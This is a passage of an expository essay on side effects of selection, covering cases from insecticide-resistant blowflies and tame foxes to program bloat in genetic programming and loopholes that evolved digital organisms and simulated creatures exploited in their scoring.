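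About 70 per cent of the larvae that spend the winter dormant die, and ffrench-Constant and Bass report that resistant flies also survived the winter less well than susceptible ones. When researchers restored the modifier, the two survived about equally. Some ten years after resistance had spread, and in the absence of insecticide, resistant flies caught in the field were about as fit as susceptible ones. Breeding that broke up their other gene combinations reduced their fitness again.

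The resistance gene and the modifier are on different chromosomes, so recombination separates them. The modifier could still spread because most flies that inherited it were resistant. This case supports Pavlicev and Wagner's model well. A useful mutation caused harm that lowered fitness, and a change elsewhere in the genome repaired the harm while the flies stayed resistant.

But well-documented modifiers are very rare. In 2017 ffrench-Constant and Bass knew of no other case in which researchers had identified the modifier gene for insecticide resistance. They also argued that very few studies properly measure how much resistance reduces fitness, by having related strains compete in the field. The shortage of examples could therefore mean that compensation is uncommon, or that biologists have seldom used methods that would detect it.

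Insects have other ways to limit the harmful side effects of resistance. Some mosquitoes carry a duplicated gene with a susceptible copy next to a resistant one, and the susceptible copy preserves the gene's normal function. These mosquitoes suffer less harm than those with two resistant copies but are also less resistant. Some aphids have many copies of a gene for an enzyme that neutralises insecticide, and can switch those copies off when there is no insecticide. In both cases, the insect reduces the harm by giving up some resistance, at least temporarily.

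Resistance doesn't always reduce fitness to begin with. A different mutation in the same blowfly gene gives resistance to another insecticide, malathion, with no observed loss of fitness. Researchers found this mutation in two of 21 museum specimens collected before farmers used insecticides of this kind. So two mutations in the same gene can have similar benefits but very different side effects.

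### How often useful changes cause harm

Ghiaci, Jouhten and colleagues (2024), in *Highly parallelized laboratory evolution of wine yeasts for enhanced metabolic phenotypes*, measured the side effects of adaptation on a much larger scale. They evolved 48 wine yeasts in eight versions of artificial grape juice, with 24 populations of each yeast in each version, for a total of 9,216 populations. One version had extra sugar, for instance, and another extra alcohol. About a quarter of the populations died out during the 30 rounds of growth.

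The researchers tested 5,760 evolved populations in 18 environments that they hadn't used for selection, each with a limited source of carbon or nitrogen. The average population's growth had changed significantly in 15 of these environments. The changes were much weaker than the adaptations to the selection environments, and overall they helped growth as often as they hindered it.

Growth on the sugars galactose, mannose and maltose often improved, although nobody had selected for it. Growth with urea or certain amino acids as the only nitrogen source consistently got worse. Ghiaci and colleagues suggest that the sugar-rich juice put stronger selection on carbon use.

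Populations that had adapted to the same conditions tended to acquire the same few combinations of side effects. Random changes wouldn't follow the environment in this way, so chance probably doesn't explain all of them. But some starting strains had better or worse side effects than others, so a winemaker could evolve many populations and keep those without unwanted changes, though this would only screen out side effects that someone measures.

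An equal mix of helpful and harmful side effects fits poorly with Pavlicev and Wagner's model, which predicts that adaptation leaves damage that needs repair. But wine yeasts may not be representative. Many of the starting strains grew slowly in the grape juice, so a mutation that improved growth in general could help in several environments at once. Side effects are less likely to improve an organ that already works well.

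Experiments on the bacterium *Escherichia coli* also suggest that direct conflicts are less common than biologists have often assumed. Sane, Miranda and Agashe (2018), in *Antagonistic pleiotropy for carbon use is rare in new mutations*, collected 80 new mutations under very weak selection. They started a new culture every day from a randomly chosen colony, so harmful mutations could survive almost as easily as useful ones. They compared each mutant's growth with its immediate ancestor's on 11 foods, mostly sugars, which gave 55 possible pairs of foods.

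In about 35 per cent of the comparisons, a mutation improved growth on both foods or reduced it on both. In 11 per cent, it improved growth on one food and reduced it on the other, which biologists call antagonistic pleiotropy. If the effects on the two foods were unrelated, this would have happened about 16 per cent of the time. Among beneficial mutations, it happened only about 4 per cent of the time.

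Even so, 72 of the 80 mutations showed a conflict for at least one pair of foods. A given mutation probably won't cause a particular side effect, but nearly all have at least one. The measurements covered only growth on similar foods, whereas a mutation that changes an animal's body may disturb functions that have much less in common.

### Crickets that stopped singing

On the Hawaiian island of Kauai, the song of male field crickets attracted both mates and a deadly parasitic fly. Between 2001 and 2003, a mutation called *flatwing* appeared that removed the sound-producing structures from males' wings. By 2004 more than 90 per cent of males were silent, and by 2018 researchers could find no singing males.

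The mutation protects males from the fly but has serious side effects. Silent males can't call mates from a distance, although they still use energy moving their wings as if singing. They court less successfully and do worse in fights. Females with *flatwing* grow more slowly and more often fail to mate. The mutation spread anyway because the benefit of avoiding the fly outweighed these harms, as the covariance view would predict.

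Zhang, Blaxter and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal genomics in Hawaiian crickets reveals compensatory intragenomic coadaptation during adaptive evolution*, looked for the source of these harms in the crickets' DNA. They found that a stretch of about 20 million DNA letters around the mutation had stayed together for more than 32 generations. It was not linked this way in Australian crickets, which lack the *flatwing* mutation. The stretch includes relatives of genes that affect fertility in mice and scent recognition in fruit flies.

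Some of the harm may therefore come from neighbouring genes that spread with *flatwing*, and recombination could in principle remove it. But once nearly every cricket carried the mutation, few chromosomes without those neighbours were left to recombine with. The mutation is most likely in or near *doublesex*, a gene that controls differences between male and female insects, and a change there could easily have many effects by itself. Nobody has identified the exact mutation, so the share of the harm due to pleiotropy is unknown.

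To look for compensation, Zhang and colleagues compared ten males from each of three years, excluding the region around *flatwing*. They found signs of selection in 190 genes between 2012 and 2017, and in 360 between 2017 and 2018, when the last singers disappeared. The later set included more genes related to muscles and movement. That makes sense if crickets in a silent population have to walk farther to find a mate, and laboratory work suggests that extra movement can compensate for the missing song.

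This evidence of repair in the wild is suggestive, but weaker than the evidence from blowflies. Only about four generations passed between 2017 and 2018, and the samples were small, although the researchers used repeated resampling to discard unreliable results. They inferred the functions of many genes from what is known in other species. They also didn't show that crickets with the new variants leave more offspring. A direct test would compare the mating success of silent males with and without one of these variants.

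### Harm in old age

Compensation can do little to reduce a harm that hardly affects reproduction. In ageing, for example, a mutation may help an animal reproduce early in life but damage its health later. Selection favours the mutation because most of the animal's offspring are born before the damage appears.

Suppose a mutation gives its carriers 2 per cent more offspring but kills half of them at an age by which they would normally have had 99 per cent of their young. The deaths reduce the carriers' offspring by half of the remaining 1 per cent, or 0.5 per cent. The mutation still has a net advantage of about 1.5 per cent, so it spreads. A second mutation that prevented all of those deaths would add only about 0.5 per cent more offspring. That advantage is too small, by Gould and Lewontin's rule of thumb, for selection to act on reliably in a population of 200 or fewer.

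Experiments on fruit flies fit this explanation. *Evolution, Chance, and Aging* (Frankel and Rogina, 2021) describes how several laboratories bred only from flies that reproduced late in life. Flies had to survive to a later age to be selected, and the population evolved longer lives. Selection for early reproduction led to shorter lives.

Antagonistic pleiotropy predicts the second result, but mutation accumulation could also cause it. If flies breed only when young, selection stops acting against variants that harm older flies, including variants with no early benefit. As a result, the harm becomes more common even though it is not linked to a useful trait.

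Early reproduction and long life aren't always in conflict. Fruit flies with a mutation called *Indy* live longer and, on a normal diet, also lay more eggs. Frankel and Rogina report that about 4 per cent of the genes tested in one large fruit-fly study extended life when disrupted. Mutations that delay death are therefore possible, at least in the laboratory, although some may have harmful effects that the experiments didn't measure.

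### Abilities that bacteria lost on glucose

The glucose-fed bacteria mentioned earlier, *E. coli* from Richard Lenski's long-term experiment, have become worse at using some other foods, and here too researchers disagree about which of the two explanations applies. Cooper and Lenski attributed such losses to antagonistic pleiotropy. Sane and colleagues cite later work, including a study by Leiby and Marx, that instead attributes them to the decay of unused functions.

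The two explanations predict different patterns of loss. If useful mutations caused the damage, most losses should occur early, when the bacteria were adapting fastest, and several populations should lose the same abilities. If unused functions simply decayed, losses should build up gradually and be greater in populations with high mutation rates. Both processes could operate in the same population, so evidence for one doesn't exclude the other.

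Sane and colleagues' results give some support to decay, since they found few beneficial mutations that improved growth on one food and reduced it on another. They also cite earlier studies of beneficial *E. coli* mutations in which conflicts were uncommon. This evidence doesn't show what happened to a particular ability in Lenski's bacteria, because a few mutations with large effects could have caused much of the loss even if most mutations caused none.

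The cause matters to anyone who wants to prevent the loss. If an ability decayed because the bacteria didn't use it, occasionally feeding them the relevant food should preserve it with little effect on their growth on glucose. If adaptation to glucose damaged the ability, the same change in diet would slow that adaptation until a better mutation or a compensating one appeared. Selection for glucose use would not be the cause of decay from disuse, which would also occur in bacteria that weren't adapting to glucose, as long as they never needed the other food.

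### Tame foxes with floppy ears

The best-known example of a harmless side effect comes from a Soviet experiment that the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began in 1959. He started with 30 male and 100 female silver foxes from fur farms and bred those that reacted least fearfully to people. *Human Social Evolution* reports that he bred about the tamest 10 per cent of each generation. According to the usual story, within ten generations the foxes sought human attention and also had floppy ears, curled tails and patchy coats.

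Many domestic animals seem to share such traits, which biologists call the domestication syndrome. One proposed explanation is pleiotropy through neural crest cells, which appear in the early embryo and give rise to many tissues, including pigment cells and parts of the face. If selection for tameness altered these cells, it could change an animal's coat and skull along with its behaviour.

In *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019) showed that most of the supposed side effects were present decades before Belyaev's experiment. His foxes descended from foxes bred in captivity on Prince Edward Island in Canada since the late nineteenth century. Breeders there had deliberately selected white markings, some adult foxes had floppy ears, and photographs from 1922 show foxes that were friendly with people.

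Lord and colleagues argue that a side effect of selection for tameness should appear or quickly become more common when that selection begins. It should be significantly more common in the selected foxes than in unselected ones, and within the selected population the tamest foxes should be the likeliest to have it. They collected the published frequencies:

| Trait | Selected foxes | Unselected foxes |
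|---|---|---|
| White patches | 12% | 1% |
| Curled tail | 9% | 1% |
| Brown mottling | 0.45% | 0.09% |
| Ears slow to stand up | 0.23% | 0.17% |

The frequency of floppy ears differs between the two populations by only 6 foxes in 10,000. The gaps for white patches and curled tails are much larger, but both populations descended from small numbers of foxes, so chance could have produced those gaps. Lord and colleagues found no data on whether tamer individuals were more likely to have any of the traits in the table. A genetic study of rats selected for tameness found that white spotting and reduced fear were not inherited together.

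The foxes' longer breeding season may result directly from their reduced fear. Chronic stress limits reproduction in captivity, and the unselected foxes had higher levels of stress hormones. An early report from the experiment found that less fearful foxes bred earlier, and that those that became more fearful with age no longer did.

A later study of fox skulls partly supports the historical objection. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* found larger differences between wild and farm foxes than between the selected and unselected farm populations, which still differed from each other. This suggests that much of the change in skull shape came before 1959, though the samples were small.

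*Defining the Domestication Syndrome* accepts some of Lord and colleagues' points about the foxes' origins but argues that their criteria are so strict that they exclude traits found in nearly all domestic animals. Kukekova (2012) noted that most farm foxes remained fearful or aggressive towards people until Belyaev's selection began, despite their long history in captivity. A more recent paper proposes a different cause for the shared traits in its title, *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome*.

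The Canadian records rule out the claim that selection for tameness first created floppy ears and white patches, but selection could still have made white patches more common by spreading a variant that already existed. To test this, researchers could check whether the tamer cubs in a litter more often have patches. They could also repeat the selection in several separate fox populations and see whether patches increase in most of them, as pleiotropy would predict, or in only a few.

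## Does selection strip out useless code? Evidence from evolved programs and genomes

Researchers who evolve programs can repeat a run a hundred times, count every instruction and turn selection off to see what changes, whereas repeating Belyaev's fox experiment would take decades. They therefore know more about what makes programs long than about what causes most other side effects. Selection lengthens programs in some of these experiments and shortens them in others.

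### Programs that keep growing

In the early 1990s, users of genetic programming noticed that their programs kept getting longer without getting much better, which they called bloat. *Computational Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming* (2018) quotes a standard definition: "program growth without (significant) return in terms of fitness". Growth alone isn't bloat, because a run usually starts with small random programs that may need more instructions to do the job.

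In *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations*, Langdon (2017) let programs bloat for thousands of generations. The programs were trees of logical functions such as AND and OR. Each program received six binary inputs and had to use two of them to select which of the other four to output. Its score was the number of the 64 possible input combinations it answered correctly. Each new generation had 500 programs, all produced without mutation by crossover, which replaces a branch of one parent with a branch from another.

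In a typical run, the whole population first got full marks in generation 312, but the programs kept growing. One program from generation 400 had 15,495 instructions, and only 111 of them affected its output. By generation 4,000 the longest program had 328,723 instructions, although the useful part had hardly changed.

Useless code arises easily in such trees. AND returns 0 whenever either input is 0, so if one branch below it always produces 0, the other branch, however large, has no effect on the output.

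These instructions use the experimenter's memory and computing time, but the score counts only correct answers, so the removal view doesn't predict that selection will delete them. It also doesn't explain why they multiply.

### Protection, abundance and crossover bias

One explanation for why useless code survives selection is that it protects useful code. Langdon traces this idea to Andrew Singleton, whom Walter Tackett credited in a 1994 thesis. Crossover cuts a program at one random point. If 100 of its 200 instructions are useful, the cut hits useful code half the time. With 900 useless instructions instead of 100, the cut hits useful code only one time in ten. The longer program scores no better than the shorter one, but more of its offspring still work.

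*The Evolution of Size and Shape* (Langdon, Soule and colleagues, 1999) gives another explanation, which is that most of the programs with any given score are long. With the four functions and six inputs in Langdon's later experiment, there are 84 times as many possible trees with 11 functions as with 10. Above a certain length, the share of programs that get a particular score hardly depends on length. A search that wanders among equally good programs would therefore tend to end up among long ones.

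The crossover bias explanation starts from the fact that crossover adds as much code as it removes, on average. If two programs of 15 instructions swap branches of 13 and 1, the offspring have 3 and 27 instructions, so the average is still 15. But a program with three instructions is probably too simple to score well, so selection discards it and keeps the long one. Banzhaf and Bakurov (2024), in *On the Nature of the Phenotype in Tree Genetic Programming*, describe a model by Dignum and Poli in which this process causes bloat whenever good programs must exceed some minimum size.

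### Experiments that separate the explanations

Turning selection off stops the steady growth. According to Banzhaf and Bakurov, Tackett found that programs grew in proportion to selection pressure and didn't bloat when the computer ignored their scores. In Langdon's runs without selection, average size rose and fell at random. So crossover alone doesn't lengthen programs, and on these tasks stronger selection produced more useless code.

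Bloat can also occur without a bias toward adding code. In *Bridging Fitness With Search Spaces By Fitness Supremums* (2025), programs made of lists of instructions kept growing even though instructions were equally likely to be added or removed. Longer programs had no general advantage, since longer randomly generated programs made larger errors on average.

Langdon's experiment is a better test of the three explanations. In about a third of the generations after 312, every program had a perfect score, so selection had nothing to act on. Average size changed at random in those generations, but it should have kept growing if the abundance of long programs were enough to cause bloat. In the remaining generations, crossover had broken at least one program. Broken programs tended to be smaller than average, so selection raised the average size by removing them.

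On the crossover bias explanation, the broken programs are small because crossover shortened them. Langdon examined 6,695 low-scoring offspring whose parents both had perfect scores. Crossover had shortened about half of them and lengthened 30 per cent. But in 90 per cent of cases, the parent that supplied the root of the tree was already smaller than average, and this mattered far more than the change in size during crossover. Small parents had more broken offspring, as the protection explanation predicts.

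He also measured this protection. Much of the useless code lay below branches whose output was the same for every input. In the 500 generations after the population first got full marks, 99.6 per cent of crossovers changed only code in these regions. About 0.4 per cent of the resulting offspring lost marks, compared with about 40 per cent when crossover changed code elsewhere.

*Faster Genetic Programming GPquick via multicore and Advanced Vector Extensions* (2019) describes an exception. In one run, the population quickly settled on a small, high-scoring tree that crossover could copy intact for a million generations. The programs therefore needed little protection from disruption by crossover, and they stayed small.

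Protection is therefore probably the main cause of bloat late in these runs. Crossover bias may still matter earlier, when many programs are too small to score well.

If protection drives bloat, growth should stop once crossover almost never hits useful code. Langdon suggested that this happens when the length of a program is about

population size × number of useful instructions

With 500 programs and an average of 497 useful instructions, the limit would be 248,500. He tested the idea in ten runs with populations of 50, for which he expected a limit of about 25,000. Over 100,000 generations, the largest programs reached between 3.6 million and 115 million instructions, but by the end of each run the average size had fallen to 6 per cent or less of that run's maximum. The median of the average sizes was 42,507. Bloat was limited, but the formula predicts the limit only roughly.

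Programs may bloat less when language models write the changes. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, analysed 121 such runs. The median length of the best program increased by a third on mathematical tasks and stayed about the same on programming contests. But the final program was typically only six steps of descent from the original on the mathematical tasks and four on the contests, so these runs don't show what would happen over hundreds of generations. (Reinforcement learning can also lengthen a language model's answers, but that is a change in its output, not its code.)

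### An equation for average length

Poli and McPhee (2008), in *Covariant Parsimony Pressure for Genetic Programming*, showed that the Price equation applies directly to program length. They considered crossover that treats both parents alike, which redistributes code among programs but doesn't change the average length. The transmission term is then zero on average. If *ℓ* is a program's length in nodes, the functions and inputs that make up its tree, and programs become parents in proportion to their fitness *f*, the expected change in average length is

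Δ*ℓ̄* = Cov(*ℓ*, *f*)/*f̄*

If the covariance is 12 and average fitness is 10, programs grow by 1.2 nodes per generation.

Protection from crossover damage can explain why the covariance is positive, which the equation alone does not. When crossover breaks the offspring of short parents, it adds short, low-scoring programs to the population. Longer programs then tend to have higher scores, even if no useless instruction has ever improved an answer.

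The equation also shows that an abundance of possible long programs isn't enough to make average length grow. If every program has the same fitness, the covariance is zero and average length isn't expected to change. Abundance can contribute to growth only if long offspring are more likely than short ones to score well.

### Penalties for length

The most common way to control bloat is parsimony pressure, which subtracts a penalty *c* for every node. A program's new fitness is *f* − *cℓ*, and its covariance with length is

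Cov(*ℓ*, *f*) − *c* Var(*ℓ*)

Growth stops when this is zero, so the penalty should be

*c* = Cov(*ℓ*, *f*)/Var(*ℓ*)

If the variance of length is 400, the penalty is 12/400 = 0.03 per node. This is the slope of the best-fit line for fitness against length, so the penalty cancels the average advantage of longer programs. Suppose the average program has 100 nodes:

| Penalty per node | Average fitness after the penalty | Expected change in length per generation |
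|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | +1.2 nodes |
| 0.01 | 9 | +0.9 nodes |
| 0.03 | 7 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 5 | −1.6 nodes |

A fixed penalty soon becomes too large or too small, because the covariance and variance change as the population evolves. If the variance rose to 1,600 and the covariance stayed at 12, a penalty of 0.0075 would be enough to stop growth, and 0.03 would make the programs shrink. Poli and McPhee recalculated the penalty during each run and kept average length close to a target, even when the target rose in some phases and fell in others.

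Controlling length doesn't guarantee good solutions. With a penalty of 0.03 per node, a change that adds 20 nodes must raise fitness by more than 0.6, so selection will reject smaller improvements of that length. If the penalty is much too high, the easiest way to score well is to be short. Long programs then give way to an exploit, in which evolution produces tiny programs that don't do the job.

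Gentler methods control program length without penalizing each node. *Computational Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming* describes one that prefers the shorter program only when two have equal fitness. Another treats fitness and length as separate objectives and keeps a program unless some other program is at least as good on both and better on at least one. With either method, a small improvement can survive even if it needs a lot of code.

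Size-fair crossover can also help by limiting the size of the new branch according to the size of the one it replaces, so a program can't gain a huge branch in exchange for a tiny one. Langdon found in *Size Fair and Homologous Tree Genetic Programming Crossovers* that this considerably reduced growth without harming performance.

Researchers can also remove useless code from copies of the programs, without affecting how the programs evolve. Banzhaf and Bakurov compare the outputs of all the branches in a tree and replace large branches with smaller ones that give the same outputs, which makes the programs much shorter. However, two branches that agree on every training example may differ on a new input, so code that looks redundant in training could matter later.

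### Compression in Avida

In Avida, as in Tierra, shorter programs copy themselves faster. Ofria, Adami and Collier, in *Selective Pressures on Genomes in Molecular Evolution*, call this pressure "compression selection". To observe it, they took organisms that had evolved in a complex environment, where calculations earned extra processor time, and moved them to a simple one, where every organism received the same amount. The organisms could then gain an advantage only by copying faster.

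The experiment had 100 trials, each with a population of 3,600 organisms. On average, the genomes became shorter and copying became faster as the organisms lost code for calculations that were no longer rewarded. This is consistent with the view that selection removes useless code.

In other experiments, Ofria and colleagues gave longer genomes proportionally more processor time, which cancelled the disadvantage of length. They started with a 20-instruction organism in environments that rewarded 0, 10 or 78 calculations. Genomes grew longer in the more complex environments, where the extra code could perform rewarded calculations. Unlike bloat, this growth came with large increases in fitness.

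These experiments don't isolate the effect of copying time, because the researchers also changed the starting organism. A direct test would put the same complex organisms in the simple environment, with and without extra processor time to make up for the time it takes to copy a longer genome. If copying time caused the shrinkage, the genomes should shrink much less with the extra processor time.

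### Spiegelman's RNA

Sol Spiegelman's group had already observed compression in real molecules. They worked with Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria and stores its genes in RNA. An enzyme called replicase copies this RNA. In *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule* (1967), Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman asked what would happen to the RNA if it only had to multiply as fast as possible.

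Researchers put viral RNA in a test tube with replicase and the building blocks of RNA. After 20 minutes they moved a small sample to a fresh tube, and they repeated this 74 times. They gradually cut the time in each tube to 5 minutes, which favoured the molecules that finished copying first. Since they supplied the replicase, the RNA no longer needed the genes that help a virus make it. It also didn't need the genes for the virus's protein coat.

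By the 74th transfer, the RNA had lost 83 per cent of its original length and produced new molecules 15 times as fast as the original. The shorter length alone would make it multiply about six times as fast if the replicase enzyme added letters at the same rate. The rest of the gain came from a 2.6-fold increase in the rate at which the reaction produced RNA. Mills and colleagues suggested that the shortened molecule also interacted more efficiently with the enzyme.

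The RNA lost its ability to infect bacteria much earlier, after the fourth transfer, when each tube still had 20 minutes for copying. Repeated copying in test tubes doesn't always have this effect. The National Library of Medicine's *RNA Replicase and Spiegelman's "Little Monster," 1961-1969* describes a 1965 series of 15 transfers that ended with RNA as infectious as the natural kind.

The 1967 paper reports a single series, with no parallel one in which the RNA had more time, so it doesn't show how much the shorter intervals contributed. But the surviving RNA wasn't just a collection of random fragments, because the replicase can't finish copying those, so selection had kept the sequences that the replicase needed.

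### What decides between growth and shrinkage

Useless code spreads when programs that contain more of it leave more working offspring, and shrinks when they leave fewer. How variation arises affects this as much as the score does. In Langdon's experiment, crossover made one cut per offspring regardless of length, so extra code drew cuts away from useful code. In Avida, each instruction has its own chance of mutating during copying. If *R* is that chance and *ν* is the share of mutations that do no harm, the chance that a copy of *ℓ* instructions still works as well as its parent is

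(1 − *R* + *νR*)*ˡ*

where the exponent is the length *ℓ*. At the 0.75 per cent mutation rate in the compression experiment, a program with 20 essential instructions has an 86 per cent chance. If it acquires 80 useless instructions, *ν* rises from 0 to 0.8 and the chance is still 86 per cent. The extra code offers no protection and takes time to copy.

A simple model shows what happens when length both protects a program and slows it down. Suppose a program has *a* useful instructions and *n* in total, each offspring undergoes one cut, and a cut in useful code is fatal with probability *k*. If copying time is proportional to length, the rate at which the program produces working offspring is proportional to

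(1 − *ka*/*n*)/*n*

This is highest when *n* = 2*ka*. If every cut in useful code is fatal, a program with 100 useful instructions does best with another 100 useless ones. If at most half are fatal, it does best with none. So even a substantial copying penalty wouldn't remove all the useless code if that code prevented enough damage.

Population size also affects whether selection removes useless DNA from genomes. In species with small effective populations, such DNA could persist because the harm it does is too small for selection to act on. The survival of non-coding DNA therefore isn't good evidence that it has a function. Banzhaf and Bakurov suggest that it must have some evolutionary importance, since natural selection would otherwise have eliminated it to save energy. Some of it does control when genes are active, but the rest could be useless DNA that selection hasn't removed.

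Whether code is useless depends on what the score measures. The Avida organisms lost the ability to perform calculations, and Spiegelman's RNA lost the ability to infect bacteria and make new viruses. A researcher who valued either ability would regard its loss as damage, even though selection for copying speed had worked well. Spiegelman's group could have preserved the RNA's ability to infect by passing it through living bacteria between test tubes, so that only molecules able to produce new viruses continued to the next round.

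## Does closing one loophole end the exploits? Evidence from digital evolution

Passing the RNA through living bacteria would have changed the score to protect an ability. Researchers also change the score to remove an exploit they have discovered. They rewrite the formula, or fix the simulator that supplies its numbers, and run selection again. What evolves next helps show whether exploits are temporary or a normal product of selection.

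The most useful accounts of such repairs are in Lehman and colleagues' collection.

### Organisms that stopped copying when tested

Charles Ofria was studying how digital organisms evolve to cope with a high mutation rate. His organisms could adapt by performing rewarded tasks, which made them copy themselves faster, or by evolving code that mutations rarely damage. He wanted to study only the second kind, so he tried to block the first. After each mutation, the system paused, measured how fast the mutant copied itself in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it was faster than its parent.

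Copying speed stayed level at first, then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment supplied the same inputs every time. Some organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs, so they passed the test. In the main environment, where the inputs were different, they copied faster than their ancestors.

Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as those in the main environment. This helped, but copying speed continued to rise. The organisms now randomly performed the tasks that raised their speed only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing the test, and if it passed, it could benefit from the task afterwards.

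Repeating the test would have made this harder without preventing it. An organism passes a test by not performing the task during it. One that performs the task half the time passes ten independent tests only about once in 1,000 attempts, but one that performs it a tenth of the time passes all ten in 35 per cent of attempts. The second organism gains less speed from the task, but selection can still favour a small gain.

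The successful fix tracked copying speed along each line of descent and removed, during the run, any organism that would otherwise have outpaced its ancestors. The earlier rules relied on a sample of behaviour from a separate test, so an organism could benefit from copying itself slowly in the test and quickly elsewhere. The new rule removed that advantage.

### Towers, poles and overlapping atoms

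Peter Krcah followed Karl Sims's work with a different simulator and bred creatures to jump. He scored each one by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. This produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm. It also occasionally produced a tall tower that scored well without moving.

Krcah changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that started closest to the ground, so a motionless tower would score almost nothing. Some of the creatures that evolved next were extremely tall and scored nearly ten times higher than before. Judged by score alone, they looked like a great success, but when Krcah watched them move, he saw a few large blocks on top of a long, thin pole. The creature kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot into the air.

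The foot of a somersaulting pole can rise about as high as the pole is long, so the second score, like the first, rewarded height. Lehman and colleagues report no third version. A third score could measure the gap between the ground and whichever block is lowest at each moment. A tower would then score nothing and a somersaulting pole very little, but the score could still reward creatures that exploit faults in the simulator.

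William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, similar to the hollow cages called buckyballs. They scored each arrangement using a well-tested model of the forces between the atoms, with lower energy scoring better. Evolution found an arrangement with very low energy in which all the atoms were at the same point. The physicists changed the model to prevent this, but the next result also had very low energy and broke a different law of physics, and the physicists then ended the collaboration.

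A physics model can be accurate for arrangements that occur in nature and badly wrong for impossible ones. Physicists who use it only on realistic arrangements may never notice the errors. Selection, however, keeps whatever has the lowest calculated energy, including an impossible arrangement that appears stable only because of an error in the model. If the model contains many such errors, correcting one leads selection to exploit whichever remaining error lowers the calculated energy most.

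### Repairs followed by realistic movement

Sims had more success with two faults in his simulator. When he evolved swimmers, some twitched small body parts very quickly and moved through the water at unrealistic speeds. The simulator used the Euler method, which calculates movement in short time steps and treats speeds and forces as constant during each step. Errors build up when something moves quickly. In the textbook case of a weight on a spring, each step changes the energy from *E* to

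*E*(1 + *ω*²*h*²)

where *h* is the length of the step and *ω* measures how fast the weight oscillates. If *ωh* is 0.01, the energy grows by 1 per cent in 100 steps. If the weight oscillates ten times as fast, the energy grows to 2.7 times its original value in the same number of steps. Real springs don't gain energy like this, but a simulated creature can use the error to swim.

The jumpers exploited a fault in how the program handled collisions. A creature could launch itself into the air by knocking the corners of two of its own body parts together in a certain way. After Sims fixed both faults, the creatures evolved many other ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

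The developers of NERO, a video game released in 2005, had a similar experience. Players trained evolving robots and put up walls to teach them to go around obstacles. Instead, the robots repeatedly evolved a wiggle that exploited a little-known bug in the game's software and let them walk up the walls. Once the developers fixed the bug, the robots walked around the walls.

Removing an ability can be less effective than fixing a fault. In another experiment, researchers evolved ways for a robot arm to move a small box around a table. They then disabled the gripper so it couldn't open or close, and expected the arm to do little more than push the box. Some evolved movements struck the box in a way that forced the gripper open, and the arm could then hold and carry the box.

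### What the repairs led to

The table also includes the networks of Ellefsen and colleagues, which had relied on food and poison appearing alternately.

| Case | First repair | What evolved next | Last reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofria's organisms | Random inputs in the test | Organisms that performed tasks only some of the time | Tracking each lineage stopped the exploit |
| Krcah's jumpers | Score the block that started lowest | Somersaulting poles | No further repair reported |
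| Punch's carbon atoms | No atoms at the same point | Another impossible arrangement | The physicists left |
| Sims's swimmers and jumpers | Corrected physics | Realistic movement | Repair held |
| NERO's robots | Corrected wall-climbing bug | Robots that walked around walls | Repair held |
| Ellefsen's networks | Food and poison in random order | No new exploit reported | Repair held |

A new exploit followed the first repair in three of the six cases, but this is not an estimate of how often repairs fail, because a collection of surprising stories probably over-represents repairs that led to a second exploit. But a repair would count as successful if nobody noticed the exploit that followed it. The collection also omits how many attempts it took to solve GenProg's problems.

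None of the original exploits is reported to have survived its repair, which fits the covariance view. The repairs that held differ from those that failed. Sims and the NERO team corrected faults in simulators that otherwise worked well enough for the task, and Ofria eventually measured copying speed where it mattered. In the repairs that failed, Krcah replaced one indirect measure of jumping with another, and the physicists corrected one error in a model that contained at least one more. This difference is a reasonable explanation for why some repairs held, but six cases can't establish it.

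Researchers usually don't know how many loopholes remain. In the Atari game *Q\*bert*, an evolutionary algorithm found a sequence of moves that kept the game on the first level while it continued to award points. This raised the highest score for evolutionary algorithms from about 24,000 to nearly a million. People had been playing *Q\*bert* for decades, but its original developers, who had worked on a different version, didn't know about the bug.

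### A circuit that depended on its surroundings

Another way to prevent exploits is to vary the conditions during selection, so that candidates can't rely on accidental details. Adrian Thompson's tone-detecting circuit shows what can happen without such variation. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes how he evolved the settings of 100 cells on a reconfigurable chip to distinguish a tone of 1,000 cycles per second from one of 10,000. The circuit had no clock. Each cell responded within a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone took a million nanoseconds.

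Thompson had to close one loophole in his scoring formula before evolution could succeed. His equipment measured the circuit's average output voltage during each tone, and the score was the difference between the two averages. Because the equipment responded slightly differently to the two tones, a circuit that merely copied its input to its output got a small positive score. Evolution got stuck on these circuits until he adjusted the formula so that they scored zero.

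The evolved circuit relied partly on unconnected components and on the laboratory's temperature. The temperature had varied by about 10°C during the experiment, and the circuit worked perfectly throughout that range. It began to make errors when he heated the chip to 43°C or cooled it to 23.5°C. The circuit's position on the chip had never changed during the experiment, and when he moved the best circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent. The circuit therefore tolerated the temperature variation it had experienced but not a new position, although a single circuit can't show that the earlier variation caused the tolerance.

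After 100 more generations in the new position, the population again included a perfect circuit. That circuit did worse when Thompson moved the population back to the old position, but another member worked perfectly there.

Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, used modern chips and found an even stronger dependence on the individual chip. They evolved a circuit to produce pulses at a chosen rate and loaded it onto three other chips of the same model. It produced no measurable output on two of them and ran at a completely different rate on the third. A simple oscillator they had designed by hand ran on all four chips they tried, at frequencies within about 6 per cent of one another.

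### The oscillator that became a radio

Paul Layzell tried to use ten transistors to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate. He aimed for 25,000 cycles per second without the capacitors that engineers normally use for timing. In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, Bird and Layzell describe how the experiment guarded against two false readings.

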